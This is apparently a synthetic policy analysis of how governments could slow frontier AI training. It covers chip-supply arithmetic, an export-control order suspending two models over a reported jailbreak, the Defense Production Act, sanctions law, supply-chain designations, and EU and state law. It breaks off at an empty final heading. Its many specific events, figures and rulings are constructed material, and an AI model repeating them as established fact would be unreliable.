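# Levers That Could Slow Frontier AI Development Within Months

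## What frontier training depends on, and what makes a lever fast

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, do this. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). None of them makes everything it needs. Their chips come through a supply chain of very few firms, some rent nearly all their data centres, and all need electricity, a great deal of money and legal permission to continue. A lever is something that a person or body, called its holder, can withhold, order or forbid in a way that would slow frontier training.

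Speed matters because frontier training runs are growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, finds that the compute (computing power) used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, a measure that needs two years to take effect would apply to training runs about 25 times as large as those its drafters had in mind.

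Here, slowing AI development means that less computation goes into new models than otherwise would have. A government might order a developer to stop a training run. A chip shortage might leave current runs going but make the next one smaller than planned. Or a developer might keep all its chips but use more of them to serve customers. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, that a government needs largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

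Training here means the computation that creates or improves a model. It includes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do work. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. So it is far easier to prevent a new model than to take an existing one out of use.

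### What a training run consumes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists the inputs to AI as data, algorithms and compute, plus the people who put them together. Data and algorithms are hard to take away because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, so an outsider can find a large cluster of them, count them and keep them from a particular buyer. Most levers on AI therefore act on compute or on what compute needs.

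The largest training run with a public estimate, as of mid-2026, produced xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is now the common unit for comparing AI hardware, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers typically use for training. If chips reach 40% of that rate in practice, which is a reasonable assumption, 100,000 of them would need about 145 days for such a run. An order that takes a few weeks to issue could therefore arrive partway through the run.

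The large final training run is only part of the work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute to research and experiments rather than final runs. A rule that applies only to runs above a very large size could leave most of that research and experimentation unaffected.

The chips sit in data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) prices a representative 200-megawatt training campus at $8.2 billion. It would hold about 84,000 current Nvidia processors, in about 1,170 racks of 72. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. Running continuously, the campus would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

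A 200-megawatt site is no longer large. The site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $35 billion.

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet pay for much of this. Their combined capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections above $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly need outside money. The developers' own spending has grown even faster, from a smaller base. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

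The remaining input is staff, and Barnett describes the population of researchers who can meaningfully advance the frontier as relatively small. These researchers use compute for coding agents as well as for experiments. When Epoch AI looked at OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents in October 2026, it was doubling roughly every month, valued at list prices.

### From lithography machine to running cluster

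The chain starts in the Netherlands, where ASML builds the only machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Their most important buyer is TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American AI data centres. AI chips now bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue, according to Morgan's *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (2026).

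Other companies design the chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, and Huawei's for a small but growing share. Google develops its chips with Broadcom, which shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory mounted beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that shortages of such parts will hold chip output well below what the lithography machines could support.

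Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the chips into servers and racks, most of which large technology companies buy. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from these companies and from specialists such as CoreWeave. The laboratories at Google and Meta use their parent companies' hardware.

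Every step in the chain adds a delay. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Once a building is ready, the rest goes quickly. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of hardware and the first income from it, and by late that year the gap was down to weeks. A cut at the start of the chain therefore takes longest to have an effect. If ASML stopped shipping machines, TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it has, and cloud companies would keep installing them. A developer cut off by its cloud company would lose access to that company's chips immediately.

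### Installed stock and new deliveries

The installed stock is the set of AI chips already working in data centres. A lever on chip factories or construction lending affects only new deliveries to that stock.

By the end of 2025, the industry had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

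If a stock has been growing by a factor of g each year and deliveries stop when it reaches size S, then after m months it is still S instead of S × g^(m/12). It is then g^(−m/12) of the size it would have been. For g = 3, that is 76% after three months, 58% after six and 33% after twelve.

Growth has recently been somewhat slower than that. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, from November 2026, put the past year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. Sales are consistent with the lower number. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at that rate too.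 The second row below uses 2.6 as the current value of g. The last two rows relax the assumption that the cut is instant and complete.

| Size of the stock, as a share of what it would have been | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 3, all deliveries stop | 76% | 58% | 33% |
| g = 2.6, all deliveries stop | 79% | 62% | 38% |
| g = 2.6, but three months of delivered chips still await installation | 100% | 79% | 49% |
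| g = 2.6, but half of all deliveries continue | 89% | 81% | 69% |

A complete stop to chip deliveries would therefore have a moderate effect after three months and a severe one after twelve. If some chips still got through, the effect would be fairly mild even after a year. The calculation doesn't account for chips wearing out, which would make the effect slightly larger.

It also treats the world's chips as one pool, which makes the lever look stronger than it is. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five frontier developers named above add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million probably running. The rest are used for things like ranking posts and advertisements, or running smaller companies' models. A developer with enough money can outbid those users or lease from a rival, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1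 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The five could get some of the remaining compute, but not all of it. If they took over every chip in the world, their compute would grow 2.6-fold, equal to a year's growth at the current rate.

Developers can also move chips from inference to training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. Raising the R&D share from half to three quarters would make up for about five months of missing growth at g = 2.6. Raising it to 100% would make up for almost nine months, but the company would lose its income from running models. These figures are upper limits because not every inference cluster has the fast connections between chips that a large training run needs. Still, a developer that cares more about its next model than about this quarter's sales could absorb a supply cut for a while.

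None of this helps a developer against a lever that acts on the installed stock or on training itself. The effect of a binding order to stop a run, or of a power loss at a data centre, doesn't depend on growth compounding first.

### Better algorithms on a frozen stock

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so models would keep improving even if no new chips arrived. Estimates of how much less computation is needed each year range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

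The low figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or slightly under threefold a year. The study covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates about threefold, but from the falling price of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists both results alongside a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement among these figures is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI's is about training and the one in *The Price of Progress* is about the price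 of inference.

The high figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, the paper tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach it, and finds that this minimum halves every two months. Part of the gap from the other estimates comes from the subjective weights the paper gives to different capability levels. More importantly, it measures how fast developers reach a level that someone has already attained, when they can borrow published methods and learn from stronger models' outputs. The 60-fold estimate is probably a better guide to how soon smaller developers could follow than to how fast the leaders move.

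Effective compute is hardware multiplied by efficiency. In a normal year, hardware grows 2.6-fold and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 7.8-fold. If the hardware stock were frozen, effective compute would grow threefold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, progress would continue at ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 2.6), or about 53% of its usual pace, and a normal year's gain would take about 22 months. If efficiency really improved 60-fold a year at the frontier, the pace would be 81% of normal, and a normal year's gain would take about 15 months.

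Efficiency would probably not improve quite as fast under a hardware freeze, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new methods. The size of the slowdown is unclear. But scarce chips also give developers a reason to put more effort into efficiency, and AI agents can take on more of the research. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stall if compute growth slows, partly because companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would likely need some restrictions on research as well.

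### Five tests for a lever

Anyone who argues that a particular lever would slow frontier training within months needs five premises:

1. The holder has lawful power to pull it.
2. The holder can decide within weeks.
3. The cut reaches training, and not only sales or future building.
4. Developers cannot get round it soon.
5. It survives courts, politics and lobbying.

The premises are separate, so a lever can do very well on four of them and still fail. A company that controls an essential part may have signed contracts that require it to deliver. A statute may let an agency act on safety grounds, but only after a product is on sale. The developer can then lose customers and still train the next model.

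A lever's speed has two parts. Time to decision runs from the event that prompts the lever's holder to act until there is a binding order or refusal. Time to effect runs from then until frontier training slows measurably. A ban on chip deliveries might take a day to sign, but with g = 2.6 the chip stock would take about three and a half months to fall a quarter short of its expected size, or six and a half if three months of chips are still waiting for installation. An order to halt a training run takes effect as soon as the developer complies, but finding or passing a law that allows it is slow.

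The fourth premise is about leakage, the movement of training to suppliers, places or methods that the lever does not reach. Geography limits leakage for now. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, so American holders of a lever can reach most of the stock. Changes in method are harder to contain. Barnett warns that developers may learn to spread a run across many small clusters, each below the size that a rule covers.

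Political resistance will depend partly on the money at stake. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's figures. Resistance is a greater problem for slower levers because it has more time to block them before they take effect. A delivery ban, for example, would have barely started to work if a court suspended it after four months. If factories had kept producing during the ban, the stockpiled chips could go into data centres as soon as it ended, and most of the lost growth in computing capacity would return within the few weeks or months that installation takes.

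## Orders to a developer under existing United States law

If an existing American law allowed an official to stop a training run, Congress would not need to pass a new one. The nearest precedent is an order that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June 2026. It cut off access to two finished models and did not restrict training, but it shows how fast the government can act on a frontier developer under existing law.

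### The order of 12 June 2026

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest and most powerful. They are the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public with safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. It gave a smaller group access to Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted.

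Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either of the two models the letter covered, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

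The letter gave no specific reason. Officials told Anthropic orally that they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its own safeguards, that worked on Fable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. By this account, Anthropic knew of the complaint before the letter arrived, although it had no notice of the letter itself.

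Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. As it understood the technique, a user asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and the company found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

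The disagreement is over how much Fable added to what attackers could already do with rival models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), whether the capability was unique to one model and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. Without public answers, outsiders can't judge whether the order was proportionate.

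Anthropic and the government negotiated daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

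To get the licence requirement lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

The order lasted 18 days and paused only access to the models. On the first night, Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that the "pause" AI safety experts had long called for might finally have happened. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, when the controls ended, so its development work had evidently continued. Anthropic lost income, but the shutdown may even have freed some chips for training, because those that had been serving Fable's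 users were less busy.

### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that a given export now needs a licence. The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules under the Act.

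BIS normally changes those rules by publishing new ones, but an is-informed letter takes effect at once, without publication or public comment. Before June, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Kessler testified that the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce alone can therefore issue a binding order within days of identifying a concern.

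Commerce had never treated access to an AI model as an export before the June order, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for the order's worldwide reach either. Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. It's hard to see how the second provision supports a ban that also covered Canadians.

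Under the rules, sending technology or source code abroad counts as an export, and so does releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the domestic kind a deemed export, because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) or the code. The main legal question about the June order is whether Anthropic has released any technology to that user.

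Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's reading a considerable stretch. BIS stated in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release. The regulations also exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because it thought existing law didn't fully cover it.

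The government has two reasonable replies. First, foreign developers can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, so access alone may transfer some of the technology. Second, the statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Rozenshtein notes that this definition arguably covers a model's answers when they would help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. The second argument is better, but it supports a control only on dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign users, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.

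No court seems likely to settle this soon. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order. The order was no longer in effect a week later. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, which is harder than arguing that it reasoned badly. A developer that ignored a letter while waiting for a ruling would risk criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation.

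### Whether such a letter could stop training

The June order got attention for cutting off customers, but its strongest legal footing was probably its rule on Anthropic's foreign employees. During a training run, researchers work directly with the model's weights and training code. If one of them is a foreign national, the company is releasing technology to a foreign person, and the difficulty about remote access does not arise. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control law.

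A letter could name a model still in training, or the technology used to develop it, and require a licence before any foreign employee worked on it. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter, read broadly, may already require a developer to obtain licences for foreign staff who build or maintain its AI infrastructure.

That would remove people from a training run without stopping it. If American citizens start a run in a data centre in Indiana and keep the weights there, nobody exports anything. The rule doesn't cover lawful permanent residents either, so a developer could reassign the work to citizens and permanent residents and continue. Sorting employees would also be much easier than sorting customers. The developer knows its employees' nationalities, so the confusion that led Anthropic to switch off its models for everyone wouldn't arise.

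How much this would slow a developer depends on who works there. Albergotti reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, and good replacements are scarce. Suddenly losing a large share of them from the main project could delay a run by weeks while others took over. The effect on recruitment would last longer, and talent would also move elsewhere. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China.

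Officials showed no sign of wanting this result. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, before he allowed the public to use Fable. Rozenshtein had pointed out that a control on the weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

An export letter could do more to hinder a training run that depends on data centres abroad, because sending model weights to another country is an ordinary export. But so much AI compute is in the United States that most developers could keep a run there.

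### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence, which it defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Three of its powers could matter to a frontier developer.

The most familiar kind is the priority order, which lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before any other. For AI, the government could order so much computing time from a developer or cloud company that little remained for training. The government would have to pay for that time. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay for its share of xAI's Colossus data centres, three months of that share alone would cost up to $3.75 billion.

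The allocation power goes further. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, and a data centre is a facility under the Act. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or prohibit the use of selected facilities. These provisions are the best textual argument in American law that the government can halt a training run. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power as a prohibition, to stop exporters from shipping masks, respirators and medical gloves abroad without approval.

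The argument against using the power this way is that Congress wrote it to get scarce things to the people who need them for defence, as the ban on mask exports did. An order that left a data centre idle would supply nobody. The same regulations reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders can't fix. The Act also forbids the president to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless that material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. A court might uphold an order to switch chips from training to defensive cybersecurity work if the government really needed the work, but it would probably see an order simply to stop training as a pretext.

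The third power is to demand information. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023 that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Grok 4's training run would have been well above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A reporting duty applies to training more directly than anything Commerce did in June, but a developer can comply fully and keep training.

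Some of these powers may have expired. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, and it let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The last confirmed expiry date is 30 September 2026, which Congress set in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill in the House would add five years. The administration acts as though the powers are still in force. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported a new use of the Act on 23 October.

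The one known threat to use the Act on a frontier developer was meant to give the military more access to AI, not to slow development. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke it to make the company supply Claude to the military without restrictions. Anthropic was refusing to allow Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. An administration that sees the models as essential to defence has little reason to use the Act to stop the training of better ones.

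### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American financial sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then block or prohibit a long list of dealings, including the "use" of "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". He can take both steps in a day.

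The case for applying it to training starts with those last words. Foreign state funds have invested in several frontier developers, and foreign lenders and lessors can have claims on data centres or chips. If such a claim counts as a foreign interest in the hardware, the president can prohibit training runs on it. He could cite the theft of model weights, or other governments' use of American models in attacks, as the foreign threat.

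Both steps are weak. A shareholder doesn't own the company's computers, so foreign investment in a developer may not bring its hardware under the Act. And if the danger comes from what an American company is building in America, the threat doesn't obviously have a foreign source. The Supreme Court has started to read the Act more narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, it held that the power to regulate imports doesn't include the power to impose tariffs, even though tariffs are more clearly about foreign trade than an order to an American developer would be.

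The *Harvard Law Review* essay judges this Act an even weaker basis than export control law for an order about access, like the one in June. One reason is that an amendment protects the exchange of "informational materials" with foreigners, a term that may cover a model and its answers. This objection is weaker against an order to stop training, because a training run inside one company doesn't send information to anyone. The other objections still apply to such an order.

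The tariff case also shows that a legally doubtful order can last a long time. The first of those tariffs had been in force for about a year when the Supreme Court ruled. A training ban that lasted that long before a court struck it down would have achieved most of its purpose, if developers obeyed it in the meantime and didn't win an early injunction.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

At the end of his meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it didn't accept "all lawful uses" of its models by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. In early March his department sent formal notices under two statutes.

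Both statutes are about what the government buys, and they let it keep a supplier out of sensitive systems if there is a risk of sabotage or of hidden, unwanted functions. The military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system or add such functions, while 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, covers the same risk from "any person". Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

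| | Military procurement law (§ 3252) | 2018 supply chain law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC |
| Emergency request | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Next step | Government appeal expected | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

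The rulings apply different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the judges did disagree about what had happened. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect.

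The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's account, finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought the dispute was about a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions, and that the company had received fair notice. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

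Even where the designation stands, it has very little effect on training. It bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in their work for the military, which takes customers from Anthropic. The company told the appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the designation doesn't take away Anthropic's chips, and the company kept spending heavily on computing throughout the dispute.

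Hegseth's original announcement was much more dangerous to Anthropic because it banned every defence contractor from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors, and Anthropic rents most of its computing power from firms like these. If they had obeyed, Anthropic might within days have lost most of its capacity to train models.

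The ban is the only American measure so far that could have stopped a frontier developer's training quickly, and it had no sound legal basis. Lin ruled that it went beyond the statute. The government had already given up defending it, and its lawyer had told her at a hearing covered by Lawfare that the ban was no longer part of the case.

An official who wanted to halt training could take some guidance from the two rulings. The appeals court deferred to a security judgement about the government's own systems, made under a law written for that purpose. The district court rejected penalties that went far beyond the government's systems and came with public attacks on the company's politics. A training order would need a suitable statute, a technical reason on the record and some chance for the developer to reply. The June letter would be weak on both the technical reason and the chance to reply.

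### The June executive order and licensing without a statute

Ten days before that letter, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 had told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to share frontier models with the government. A developer could share a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

The framework was still unpublished on 26 June, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. The government had asked the company to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI gave officials their names. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The arrangement made other customers wait but did not limit training, so OpenAI could keep working on its next model.

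Critics argue that this amounts to a licensing system that Congress never passed. A developer that declines to take part now knows that it may receive a letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies are aware his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing public rules that apply equally to everyone. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework with real standards and a defined process.

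Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but believes this should happen through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power and for protection against political favouritism in an essay days before the letter arrived.

The administration responded that the danger was urgent and the law already allowed it to act. Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Kessler said no review by other departments was necessary. He also said he expected more rules on model releases and didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

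Urgency is a fair reason to skip a long rulemaking, but it doesn't explain why the department gave no technical standard, then or afterwards. Mayer Brown describes an alternative. Once BIS knew what worried it, it could have listed the technical features that bring a model under control in the export rules' holding category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then have known which models were covered.

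The lack of a standard also gives officials more room to bargain. To get Fable back on sale, Anthropic made promises about models it hadn't yet released. Next time, an official could ask for more, such as a delay to the next training run, and hold up a finished model until the developer agreed. No statute authorises that trade, and a developer could challenge it in court. But a company losing revenue every day might prefer to agree, in which case officials would have used their power over access to slow training.

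## Shutdown powers in European law, state law and bills before Congress

European Union law already lets a regulator take an AI model off the market through a defined procedure, and critics of the June order want Congress to write a law of this kind. Several proposals would give American officials a similar power. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would also let officials suspend a model's development, which no law now in force in the European Union, California or New York allows.

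### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it puts heavier duties on the developer. Grok 4's training run used about 50 times that many operations. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

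The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92 it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

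Under the usual procedure, a contested case would probably take months. The Commission must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also hold a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes any measure. But the Act requires only that a withdrawal be necessary and appropriate, and the Commission can postpone the hearing if the matter is urgent, in which case it could perhaps act within weeks.

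The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act don't stop a training run, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission may still learn about a run early, since a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But its strongest measures restrict or withdraw a model, so they apply only once the model is on sale in Europe. A developer training in Indiana could respond by not releasing the model in Europe. It would lose European sales but keep the chips it needs to continue training.

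### Italy's block on ChatGPT

European regulators have acted much faster than this under an older law. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's president signed the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases, without first giving OpenAI a hearing. It objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages.

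OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

The Garante could move this quickly because the General Data Protection Regulation already let it ban data processing temporarily, and because it had to show only a breach of privacy rules, not that the model was dangerous. The effect was small, since OpenAI lost its Italian users for four weeks but kept its chips, models and other customers.

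Regulators can sometimes use data protection law to restrict training data. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over the social network X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. This removed only one source of text, and xAI, Grok's developer, could still train on everything else.

### What American states can stop

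California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules for up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to halt a model or a training run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban.

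California came closer to a shutdown law in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely, including stopping the training. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an order against a dangerous developer.

A state could still try general law, for example by asking a judge to treat a dangerous model as a public nuisance. The case would be novel, and the state would have to prove an imminent danger from a model that outsiders may never have seen. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, supported the state transparency laws but said transparency alone was no longer enough, so the company also wants a federal power to block deployments.

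### Three proposals for a federal order

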